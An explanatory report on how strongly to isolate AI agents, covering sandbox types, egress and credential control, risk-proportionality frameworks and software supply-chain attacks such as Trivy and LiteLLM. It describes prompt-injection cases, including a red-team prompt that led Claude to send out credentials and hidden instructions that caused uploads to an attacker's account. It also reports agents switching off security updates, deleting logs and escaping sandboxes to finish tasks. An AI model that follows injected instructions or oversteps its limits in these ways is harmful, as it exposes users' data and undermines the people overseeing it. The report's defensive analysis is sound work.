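# How Much to Isolate an AI Agent: Measured Capability, Existing Risk and Precaution

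## What it means to contain an agent, and who decides how much

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools to take actions such as running commands or browsing the web. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and AI laboratories test them to find out what a new model can do. In both settings, someone has to decide how much of the computer the agent works on, and of the networks behind it, the agent can reach. The options range from giving the agent the same access as its user to confining it to a sealed machine with no network.

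Containing an agent means that its environment enforces limits on what it can reach, whatever the agent chooses to do. The isolation level is how strong and how narrow those limits are. Raising it leaves the agent fewer ways to do harm but also makes its job harder. For example, an agent that cannot install a library or look up documentation is a worse programmer.

### What an agent does on a computer

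Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, borrow a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. A program called the runtime sends the large language model (LLM) a list of messages containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's request. The model returns text that may include a tool call, such as a shell command that runs the tests. The runtime picks out the call, executes it on the computer and adds the output to the list. It then sends the longer list back to the model, which may call tools to open a file, edit it, install a missing package and run the tests again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

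The model produces only text, and the runtime turns that text into actions. Unless someone sets a boundary, the operating system gives those actions all the permissions of the user who started the runtime, including permission to delete that user's files and read their saved passwords. Nobody reviewed the commands in advance, because they did not exist until the model wrote them.

Security engineers usually run untrusted code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can touch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does the same with agents. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the instructions come directly from the agent under test, and that testers struggle to predict which tools it will need, how capable it will be or whether it will pursue its own goals. Testers can't review all of an agent's commands in advance,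 as they could a downloaded program's code, because each command depends on what the agent has just read.

### Three sources of harm

In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models, divides the security risks of agents by whether they start with the model, the user or an outside attacker.

A model can do harm that nobody asked for, either by making a mistake or by pursuing its instructions too aggressively. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates to avoid restarts. Users can also do harm, through carelessness or malice. In another scenario from the guidance, an insider asks a patching agent to install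 an update and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

Prompt injection is one of the two main ways an outsider can attack an agent. The attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent serves someone other than its user. For example, a phishing email might cause an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. The attack works because the agent's message list mixes the user's request with everything its tools return. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agent systems and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text in the same context.

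The other way in is a malicious dependency, a third-party package that carries hostile code into the project that installs it. This attack is older than agents and does not require one, since developers often install packages by hand and the hostile code gets the developer's rights either way. Agents add a risk because they sometimes request packages whose names they have made up, and an attacker can publish malware under such a name. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists this danger among the reasons to sandbox coding agents.

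The blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has, whichever of these sources sets it off. An agent that cannot read a password file cannot leak it, whether the cause is a misunderstanding, a spiteful employee or a poisoned web page. For this reason, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. The advice on low-risk tasks is stricter than what most software companies now do.

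### Containment, supervision and training

Containment is one of three ways to keep an agent from doing damage, and people often confuse them. Training changes what a model tends to do. Supervision has a person or a second model approve or stop particular actions. Containment limits what the agent is able to do.

Training now makes models good at resisting prompt injection, but some attacks still succeed. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, rising to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Written rules in an agent's instruction files offer weaker protection than training because they only guide the model's output and, as Pirch and colleagues note, later text can override them.

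Human supervision depends on people checking what they approve. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each risky step. They approved roughly 93% of the requests and became less attentive as the requests piled up. A classifier now handles some of the approvals and catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run, so around one in six still gets through.

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how training and supervision can fail together. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to copy the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences detected nothing anomalous because the request came from the legitimate user, and the user, who might have objected,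 had supplied the prompt. Blocking outgoing traffic or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach would have stopped the theft.

Containment does not control what an agent does inside the boundary. Even in a perfect sandbox, an agent can ruin the project folder it works on. It can also write flawed or hostile code that the developer later copies out and runs with full rights. Catching such code requires someone to read it.

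In practice, developers combine the methods. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, describes a sandbox that defines what the agent can do on its own and an approval process for tasks that need to go beyond it. A tight boundary also reduces the work of supervision, because nobody has to approve steps whose worst outcome is tolerable.

### Three axes of isolation

One agent can be more isolated than another in several ways. AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (what the agent can ask for), host (how well the environment protects the machine it runs on), and network (which other systems the agent can contact). AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for its open-source testing framework Inspect, describes settings that can serve as examples of weak and strong isolation on each axis.

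| Axis | A weak setting | A strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A shell that executes any command the model writes | A single function that can only list the files in a folder |
| Host | The "local" environment, which runs commands as the current user with no sandbox | A virtual machine |
| Network | A container with outbound internet access | A container with no network |

A strong setting on one axis, such as network access, does not make up for a weak one on another, such as tools. If a tester cuts off the container's network but leaves the agent a web search tool, the agent can still reach the web, because Inspect runs that tool outside the container.

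Defaults can also leave an agent connected to the internet without anyone having decided to connect it. When a tester supplies no configuration for a Docker container, Inspect generates one with the network off. A custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, so the agent gets internet access unless the tester adds the line that disables networking.

### The usual boundaries, from weakest to strongest

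To isolate an agent from its host machine, engineers choose among a few standard boundaries, which differ mainly in how much the agent's commands share with that machine.

The lowest level of containment gives the agent the user's own permissions. Its commands run as the user and share everything with the host: files, saved credentials, running programs and network. OpenAI offers this in Codex as "danger-full-access".

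A process sandbox is the next level of isolation. The commands still run directly on the host, but the operating system checks each against a set of rules. Seatbelt does this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in this type of sandbox by default, typically confined to the current project folder and without network access. The commands share whatever the rules leave open, as well as the host's kernel, the core of the operating system through which every program gets its files, memory and connections.

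A container gives the agent its own file system and its own view of running programs, so the host's files are absent unless someone brings them in, but it still shares the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, checked the kernel version inside five sandbox products, and the one built on ordinary containers returned the host's exact version string. Because the kernel is shared, one flaw in it can be enough for an escape, which is why *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents on server clusters, calls for stronger isolation when agents run code they have generated. One option is gVisor, which places a substitute kernel between the container and the real one but slows down programs that make many requests to the kernel.

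A virtual machine has its own kernel. It shares the host's physical hardware through a layer of software called a hypervisor. It also shares any folder the user mounts. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to break the hypervisor. "MicroVMs" are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly enough for everyday use. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a microVM that gives a coding agent the project's files, a private copy of the Docker service and whatever network access the current policy permits. The agent can't see the laptop's other files, its running programs or its secrets unless the user passes them in.

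The last option is a separate machine with no network, often called air-gapped. It shares nothing with other systems while it runs, and only people can carry data to or from it. The model and every software package and container image must be on the machine beforehand, so a developer whose agent relies on a model on a vendor's servers can't use this option.

This order is useful for comparing architectures but unreliable for ranking products. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted how many of 14 kernel features with a history of exploits an attacker could reach from inside each product. The count was 5 for gVisor, 11 for the ordinary container, and between 7 and 12 for the three microVM products. Reaching a feature doesn't mean an attacker can exploit it, and in a microVM the attacker would still have to get past the hypervisor. Still, the label "microVM" is weaker evidence of isolation than a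 buyer might hope. Prasakis, who built a microVM sandbox, considers it an open question how containers or microVMs compare with a rule-based sandbox like Seatbelt, and thinks the answer depends on the attacker one has in mind.

### Why credentials and egress are separate choices

All these boundaries except the air gap protect the host but don't limit what the agent can do to everyone else. Prasakis distinguishes the "south" boundary, between the sandbox and the host, from the "north" boundary, between the sandbox and the outside world. Egress is traffic that leaves the contained environment for other systems. A virtual machine with unrestricted egress keeps malware off the laptop, but the agent can still send the project's source code to a stranger or attack a third party's server.

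Credentials increase the damage an agent can do, and isolating the machine it runs on can't prevent this. An agent with a key to a company's cloud account can delete a database on another continent from inside the strongest virtual machine, because the key works from anywhere. The remedy is to keep the key out of the agent's environment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does this on its testing platform. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all the calls to the model, so the environment where the agent runs commands holds no model key.

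Limits on egress usually rely on a list of permitted addresses, but an agent can still send data to the wrong person through an address on the list. Anthropic learned this when an outsider reported a flaw in one of its products, whose list had to include Anthropic's own servers. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's account key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account through an address the list allowed. METR warns of the same gap. Its proxy narrows the gap by checking the type of request as well as the destination, so an agent can download a repository from the main code-hosting sites but cannot upload to one.

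### Two decisions

A developer who uses a coding agent on a laptop knows the machine well, including which files are important and which keys are stored on it. The developer can also read a shell command when paying attention. Most of what they know about the model comes from what its vendor publishes. They control the sandbox setting, the approval setting, the folder the agent works in and the credentials it can reach, but not the model's training. An employer may make some of these choices for them. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI imposes a managed configuration and network policies on its own staff. The developer stands to lose work, credentials and the employer's source code, and if one of those credentials can publish software, the people who install that software are also at risk.

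Many developers seem to accept little isolation. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. He recruited respondents largely through his own professional and university networks and treats their answers as anecdotal.

The decision is different for a laboratory testing an unreleased model, because the test deliberately weakens the protection that training provides. To see what the model can do, rather than what it will do, the testers reduce its refusals, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. Safety then depends more on the boundary around the model. Beardslee's *In AI, No One Can Hear the Sandbox Scream* describes one such test, in which OpenAI measured the hacking skill of a pre-release model more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol.

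The laboratory knows more about its model than any outsider, but it needs the test to find out how good the model is at breaking the boundary, which is what matters most in setting one. It controls nearly everything else: the tools, the hardware, the network, the credentials and when to stop. Within an organisation, particular people hold that control. At AISI, senior responsible owners and technical leads decide case by case. On METR's platform, a test's author can open the network at the standard isolation level, but at the strict level it can be opened only in the configuration of the whole run. The laboratory risks its research systems and its reputation. An escape could also harm the owners of outside computers, who have no part in the decision and may not know that a test is running.

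## Proportionality: fitting isolation to risk

Isolation is proportionate when the expected harm removed by each step outweighs that step's drawbacks, and adding the next step would not be worthwhile. Expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by the resulting loss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) counts proportionality among the general principles of risk management, but also describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about the most advanced AI systems. Few people dispute the principle, but the numbers needed to apply it are hard to find.

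### The expected-loss formula

Suppose a developer can choose among several isolation levels. For each level c, let C(c) be the cost of working at that level for a year, p(c) the probability of a serious failure during the year in spite of the isolation, and L the loss that a failure would cause. The total expected cost is

T(c) = C(c) + p(c) × L

and the proportionate level is the one with the lowest total. Moving from level a to a stricter level b is worthwhile when

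C(b) − C(a) < [p(a) − p(b)] × L

The downside of an isolation level is mostly lost work. Where a boundary also limits the damage, for instance by keeping a key out of reach, L should be the loss at that level rather than one figure for all levels. Comparing all the levels is safer than moving up one at a time, because one level may not reduce risk enough to justify the lost work even though the next level does.

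Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the probability of failure, while the possible damage has grown with the access people give to agents. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine there. Isolation also prevents more useful work as agents become more capable.

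This table uses invented figures for the developer with a coding agent on a laptop. A serious failure here means that someone steals the credentials stored on the laptop.

| Isolation level | Yearly cost | Yearly probability of failure | Total if a failure costs $50,000 | Total if a failure costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own permissions | $0 | 2% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Process sandbox | $100 | 0.5% | $350 | $2,600 |
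| Virtual machine | $600 | 0.1% | $650 | $1,100 |
| Separate machine with no network | $8,000 | 0.01% | $8,005 | $8,050 |

If a failure costs $50,000, the process sandbox is the best choice, because upgrading to a virtual machine would cost another $500 a year and remove only $200 of expected harm. If a failure costs $500,000, the same upgrade removes $2,000 of expected harm, and the virtual machine becomes the best choice. Multiplying every probability by ten would have the same effect as multiplying the loss by ten, since the formula uses only their product. If the loss falls to $5,000, perhaps because the laptop holds only a hobby project, working without isolation is the cheapest option, at $100 compared with $125 for the sandbox.

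A developer who can't estimate the loss precisely can still use the formula to find the losses at which the best choice changes. With these costs and probabilities, the virtual machine is a better choice than the sandbox once a failure would cost more than $125,000, and the machine with no network is better than the virtual machine only above about $8.2 million. Most developers can tell whether their potential loss is above or below those figures, although the figures are no more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate them.

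### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, treated security as something a firm can buy a dollar at a time, and asked when it should stop. Their firm faces an attack with probability t. The attack succeeds with probability v, the firm's vulnerability, and then costs the firm λ dollars. Before any new spending, the expected loss is v × t × λ. If the firm spends z dollars, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), and the firm's net gain is

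[v − S(z, v)] × tλ − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum lowers it to zero. They analyze two families of functions for S, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both families the best sum never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and is often much lower. In one of their examples, a firm that expects to lose $400,000 does best to spend $100,000, which halves the expected loss, and accept the rest.

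The 37% is easiest to derive in the second family. Let E be the expected loss before any spending. Spending z reduces it to E × e^(−kz), where k is larger when spending is more effective. The best amount to spend is z = ln(kE)/k, the point where kE × e^(−kz) = 1 and the last dollar removes one dollar of expected loss. As a share of E, this is ln(kE)/(kE), which has a maximum value of 1/e, or about 37%. The firm spends the largest share when protection is moderately effective, because a little very effective protection removes most of the loss, while most spending on ineffective protection is wasted.

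For the developer who expects to lose $1,000 a year without isolation, the bound suggests spending no more than about $370 on containment. However, isolation doesn't fit the model well, because Gordon and Loeb point out that their result depends on having no fixed costs, and a virtual machine can't be installed in part. Suppose a failure in the laptop example would cost $7,000. The expected loss without isolation is then $140 a year. With the sandbox, its cost plus the remaining expected loss comes to $135, so it is worth buying even though it costs 71% of the original expected loss.

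The bound also fails for some smooth functions, as Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. Gordon and Loeb had left open whether it held for every function that met their conditions. Willemson started from threats that a firm can remove completely at a finite price. The best amount to spend can then approach 50% of the expected loss, or nearly 100% under a weaker smoothness condition. Some isolation measures resemble these cases. Disconnecting a machine from the network stops all uploads by an agent, whereas a better filter only makes them less likely.

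Gordon and Loeb also assume that nothing the firm does changes the probability of an attack. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains as the defender does. Across broad ranges of vulnerability, the defender needs to spend more than under the Gordon–Loeb model, sometimes as much as the whole potential loss. People who plant prompt injections can also choose their targets by weighing costs and gains. The original model is also static. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it because real attacks tend to come in bursts.

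The most serious limits concern the size of the loss and who bears it. Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral firm, which compares choices only by their average outcome. Such a firm is indifferent between an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000 and an even chance of gaining $40,000 or $60,000, because both average $50,000. Gordon and Loeb think this is reasonable for most security decisions, but they expressly exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets. The expected-loss formula has the same problem. It assigns the same value to a certain loss of $50,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 billion, though few people would swap the first for the second. A laboratory testing an unreleased model's hacking skill is closer to the excluded cases than to an ordinary firm.

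The loss λ also includes only the firm's own loss. Suppose a stolen key would cost the developer $50,000, but would also let the thief publish a poisoned update that costs other people $450,000. The developer would choose the sandbox if it counted only its own loss, and the virtual machine if it counted both, but the calculation doesn't require it to count both. The gap between the firm's own loss and the total loss is wider for the laboratory, since most of the damage from an escape could fall on outsiders.

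### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law deals with both problems by favouring the people at risk. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the definition of "reasonably practicable" from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

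Unlike ordinary cost–benefit analysis, ALARP requires an employer to adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly greater than its benefit. A measure that costs somewhat more than it saves is therefore compulsory under ALARP, but not under the expected-loss formula. HSE's examples are extreme. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate.

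HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross, but its inspectors use rules of thumb. For risks to workers, the nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3, so an employer may have to pay for a measure that costs up to three times its benefit. For risks to the public, they use 2 where the risk is low and 10 where it is high. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of hazardous installations, also raises the factor with the risk, from 1 or 2 where the risk is nearly negligible to at least 10 where it is barely tolerable.

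These factors are meant for risks to life, but applying them to the laptop shows the difference. If the loss is $50,000, moving from the sandbox to the virtual machine costs 2.5 times the harm it removes. That is too much under the expected-loss formula or a factor of 2, but a factor of 3 would require the move. Moving on to a machine with no network costs about 164 times what it saves, which is grossly disproportionate on any of these figures.

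According to the same guidance for inspectors, an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An error that large can change the best level in the laptop example, and developers have far shorter records of agent failures than engineers have of accidents at chemical plants. A factor above 1 therefore also allows for error in the estimate.

ALARP applies only below an upper limit on risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions: broadly acceptable, tolerable if reduced as far as reasonably practicable, and unacceptable. HSE rules out activities in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It sets the limit at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. For a major industrial site, it treats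 an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It regards an individual's risk of death as very low if it is below 1 in a million a year.

HSE says it sets a ceiling on risk because comparing costs and benefits alone would impose no upper limit, and because society regards some risks as unacceptable however unlikely the harm is. The stricter limit for the public suggests that a laboratory should accept less risk for outsiders than for its own staff.

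*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers set a ceiling of this kind, called a risk tolerance. One of its examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer derives the minimum strength of the safeguards from the tolerance and the measured danger of the model. This calculation doesn't include the cost of the safeguards, so a developer who can't afford them has to limit the model instead. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance, and they think regulators should do it in the long run.

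In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) agree that limits on risk are more principled than capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. But they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on, so they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk limits to help set them.

Most employers don't need to compare risk with cost themselves, because HSE accepts compliance with recognised good practice as sufficient. New technologies often lack such practice, in which case HSE expects employers to follow whatever good practice does apply and to compare risk with cost for the remaining risks. It also warns its inspectors against treating the strictest employer's precautions as the standard for everyone. By that reasoning, one laboratory's decision to test models on sealed machines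 would not oblige a software company to do the same.

The legal basis for the gross disproportion test is open to dispute. The trade magazine SHP notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act, which HSE enforces. SHP also reports that Lord Mance criticised the test in a later case, *Baker*. Even if the courts abandoned the test, there would still be a case for requiring spending beyond break-even when the person who saves money on a precaution is not the person who would be hurt.

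### Biosafety levels

Organisations that can't estimate a probability of failure often sort their work into classes and assign a set of precautions to each. The best-known scheme, used by laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, has two four-step scales. An organism's risk group reflects how dangerous it is to people, based on factors such as how easily it infects them, how ill it makes them and whether a treatment exists. The biosafety level describes the laboratory's equipment, barriers and working rules. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, a scale of safeguards for its models, on biosafety levels.

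The risk of laboratory work depends on the procedure and the competence of the people who carry it out, as well as on the organism, so a group 3 organism does not always need a level 3 laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls the belief that it does a misconception, and blames earlier editions of its own manual for encouraging it. In the *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, WHO asks laboratories to balance precautions against the risk of the particular work. In WHO's example, staff perform rapid tests for the COVID-19 virus outside any laboratory, but isolating the live virus calls for heightened containment.

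American practice is similar. According to Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups*, staff may safely handle some group 3 organisms at level 2 under certain conditions. According to a summary by the facilities-planning publisher Tradeline, laboratories following the main US manual assess the organism first, then the hazards of the procedure, and only then choose a level and any extra precautions. Virginia Tech's *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels* also requires a review of the specific experiment before choosing a level.

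The lesson carries over to agents fairly well. A model's capability corresponds to the risk group, and the task, the access and the skill of the staff correspond to the procedure and the people. The same model may need only a process sandbox when it fixes tests in a hobby project, but a sealed machine when a laboratory has reduced its refusals and asked it to attack software. Assigning one isolation level to each model would repeat the mistake WHO describes.

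The comparison with biosafety is limited because an AI agent, unlike a microbe, can look for ways out of its containment. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete an assigned task, and it finds that more capable models are better at discovering routes that nobody thought to block. A software boundary that held one model may therefore not hold its successor, whereas a biosafety cabinet that contains a microbe today will still contain it next year. Microbiologists can also draw on decades of infections when they assign an organism to a risk group. A new model has no such record, and its abilities change when someone gives it better tools.

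### RAND's security levels

Biosafety levels are based on what is being contained. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, instead defines five security levels by the strongest attacker the defences can probably stop. The levels are for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professionals who make opportunistic attempts. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the ordinary operations of leading state hacking organisations, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

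A scale like this lets people describe security by the attackers it should stop, rather than by its components, as they often do. "Our boundary should stop a skilled professional with several weeks to work" is more useful to a laboratory than "we run agents in a microVM" because someone can test it. If the laboratory's tests suggest that a model hacks about as well as such a professional, a boundary that would stop only amateurs is too weak, whatever it is built from.

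But RAND's levels describe how hard it is for outsiders to break into a system, while containment has to restrict an agent that is already inside. An outside attacker must first find a way to run code on the target's systems, which an agent already has permission to do. Weights are also easier to protect because few people need to copy them, whereas a coding agent is useless without access to the code. A laboratory could reach a high level on RAND's scale and still let a test agent send traffic anywhere on the internet. The scale is even less useful to a developer with a laptop, who usually holds no weights and faces attackers who want passwords and source code.

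### Anthropic's three product designs

Anthropic chose different boundaries for three of its products, partly based on how well the typical user can judge what an agent is about to do.

In the chat product claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on a server, and the container's files last only for the session. Claude can't touch the user's computer, so the user has nothing to supervise. The container protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates customers from one another, but it also limits what Claude can do because there is no lasting workspace.

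Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. Anthropic at first relied on approval requests, reasoning that developers can read shell commands and already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week. When users grew careless about the requests, Anthropic added a process sandbox that allows writing inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. Approval requests fell by 84%. A program outside the sandbox can still run individual commands unsandboxed, and a careless approval or a persuasive injected prompt can cause it to do so.

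Claude Cowork does general office work for people who mostly can't read shell commands, so asking them to approve commands would be pointless. Anthropic instead put the work in a virtual machine, whose boundary doesn't depend on the user's judgement. The virtual machine can access the folder the user selects and the product's own settings folder, while the user's credentials stay outside. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside, and no component could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the loop that calls the model out of the virtual machine, because users had no working agent when the machine failed to start. The code the agent writes still runs inside.

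Cowork's virtual machine lowered the chance of an escape but made some other failures harder to notice, a drawback its designers had missed. Companies install monitoring software to spot attacks on their employees' computers, and this software could not detect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs, though these provide less than live monitoring does.

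Matching isolation to the user's skill is sensible where the main danger is a bad command that an expert would recognise, but it offers little protection against an attack that the user never gets to judge. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it, and Claude Code ran a command from the project's settings file before asking whether to trust the folder.

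The scheme also leaves out much of the potential loss from a failure. A developer's laptop may hold keys for publishing software or deleting a company's servers, while an office worker's selected folder may hold a few spreadsheets. Anthropic's approach can therefore put a weaker boundary around the keys than around the spreadsheets. That is proportionate only if the developer's attention reduces the probability of failure by more than the keys increase the potential loss. But Anthropic expects drift to become harder to notice as agents write more ambitious commands.

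The user's skill also doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, which Anthropic considers separately. In April 2026 it held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the possible damage too great, whoever the users were. Staff expertise is a poor reason for a laboratory to relax the boundary when testing such a model. The staff may understand every command the agent writes, but they can't stop a harmful one if the test runs overnight and they read the log in the morning.

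## Ambient risk: what developers already accept from third-party code

Ambient risk is the risk a developer or organisation already runs without the agent. For programmers, much of it comes from third-party packages, the ready-made code used to build almost all software. A developer who hesitates to give an agent full access to a laptop has usually already given that access to hundreds of packages written by strangers. The available figures allow a rough estimate of this risk, but whether an agent should be compared with it is a separate question.

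### How a package gets the developer's permissions

Developers download packages from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on either, and that neither reviews first-time uploads. The program that installs a package runs with the developer's permissions, so any code in the package gets those permissions too, just as an uncontained agent's commands do.

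Code in a package can run during installation or only when a program loads the package. In March 2026 attackers used both methods in LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python executes every time it starts, including during installation, so installing that version was enough to run the hostile code. In version 1.82.7 the hostile code ran only when a program loaded one module, so developers who never used that module were not harmed.

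Installing a package also installs its dependencies, and their dependencies in turn. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the average JavaScript project has grown from roughly 670 third-party dependencies to over 1,100, compared with around 60 for Python. Developers choose only a few of these directly, but a malicious release of any of them can reach their laptop.

### Counting malicious packages

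Published counts of malicious packages range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands a year. The figures below come from the security company Sonatype (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*), its competitor JFrog (reported by daily.dev), the data company Databricks (reported in EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*), Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration*, and a 2025 academic paper, *One Detector Fits All*.

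| Who counted | What they counted | Commercial or other interest | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | Packages its own researchers identified as malicious | Sells a firewall against malicious packages | 2025 | 454,648 |
| JFrog | "Instances" of malicious packages | Sells package management and security | 2025 | 171,592 |
| Databricks | npm packages its scanner detected and a second source confirmed | Sells a data and AI platform | December 2025 to October 2026 | About 5,400 |
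| Phoenix Security | Package versions tied to a documented attack campaign | Sells security software | January to June 2026 | 497 |
| *One Detector Fits All* | Malicious packages found among 91,949 on PyPI | Researchers testing their own detector | 37 days | About 2.5 a day |

*MalGuard* (2025) gives the academic figure some support. It used a different detector on all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over 39 days, and its researchers confirmed 113 as malicious, or about three a day. Neither paper counts malicious packages that its detector missed.

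A few mass uploads account for much of the largest count. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* reports that a single account published over 150,000 malicious packages in days, about a third of Sonatype's total for the year. Sonatype found only 21,764 in the first quarter of 2026 (Crowdfund Insider, *Sonatype IDs 21,764 Open Source Malware Packages in Q1*, 2026), although some of the most damaging attacks on record took place that March. Reported growth rates also vary widely. For 2025, Sonatype (2026) reported growth of 75%, while the Open Source Security Foundation, a non-profit, recorded 1,444% (cited in Google's guidance on these attacks, Vanderlee and Carrera, *Batten Down Your Packages*, 2026).

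Most malicious packages reach few people. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes 219 on PyPI that drew 39,420 downloads in three months, an average of 180 each, and automated copying and scanning probably account for some of those downloads. Legitimate packages that an attacker has hijacked can reach many more people. In the Databricks study, these made up 7% of malicious packages but more than 99% of the download exposure. Databricks measured exposure by a package's usual monthly downloads, which indicate how many people could have fetched the malicious version, not how many did.

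Sonatype counted 9.8 trillion downloads of all packages, nearly all of them harmless, but SC Media reported that figure as downloads of malicious packages. In Intelligence Community News' *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index*, Sonatype concedes that volume alone is a poor measure of risk.

### Trivy, LiteLLM and Shai-Hulud

Trivy is a free scanner that organisations use to find flaws in their own software, often automatically each time they build it. On 19 March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP published a hostile version, using credentials that Trivy's maintainers had failed to revoke after an earlier break-in. The attackers also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs Trivy in automated builds, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). An organisation that had chosen a years-old version therefore received the new hostile code.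 The code collected passwords and keys, sent them to the attackers and then ran the real scan, so the output looked normal. The hostile files remained available for three to twelve hours, depending on the component. Phoenix Security (2026) estimates that more than 10,000 automated workflows used the affected components.

One victim was the European Commission, which had received the hostile version through its normal updates. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's cloud account on the day of the attack. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later. The attackers copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data from the websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. The data included names, email addresses and some email content, and an extortion group then published it.

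The Trivy attack also exposed a token that allowed the attackers to publish the hostile versions of LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the downloads at over 119,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes, while FutureSearch counted 46,996 in 46 minutes. PyPI's window is probably right, because FutureSearch also published a log that shows its own developer downloading the malware from PyPI at 11:58, half an hour after the shorter window closed. Neither figure is a count of victims, since automated systems install the same package repeatedly. The attack came to light because a bug made the malware launch copies of itself until the developer's machine froze, and without that bug it might have gone undetected for longer.

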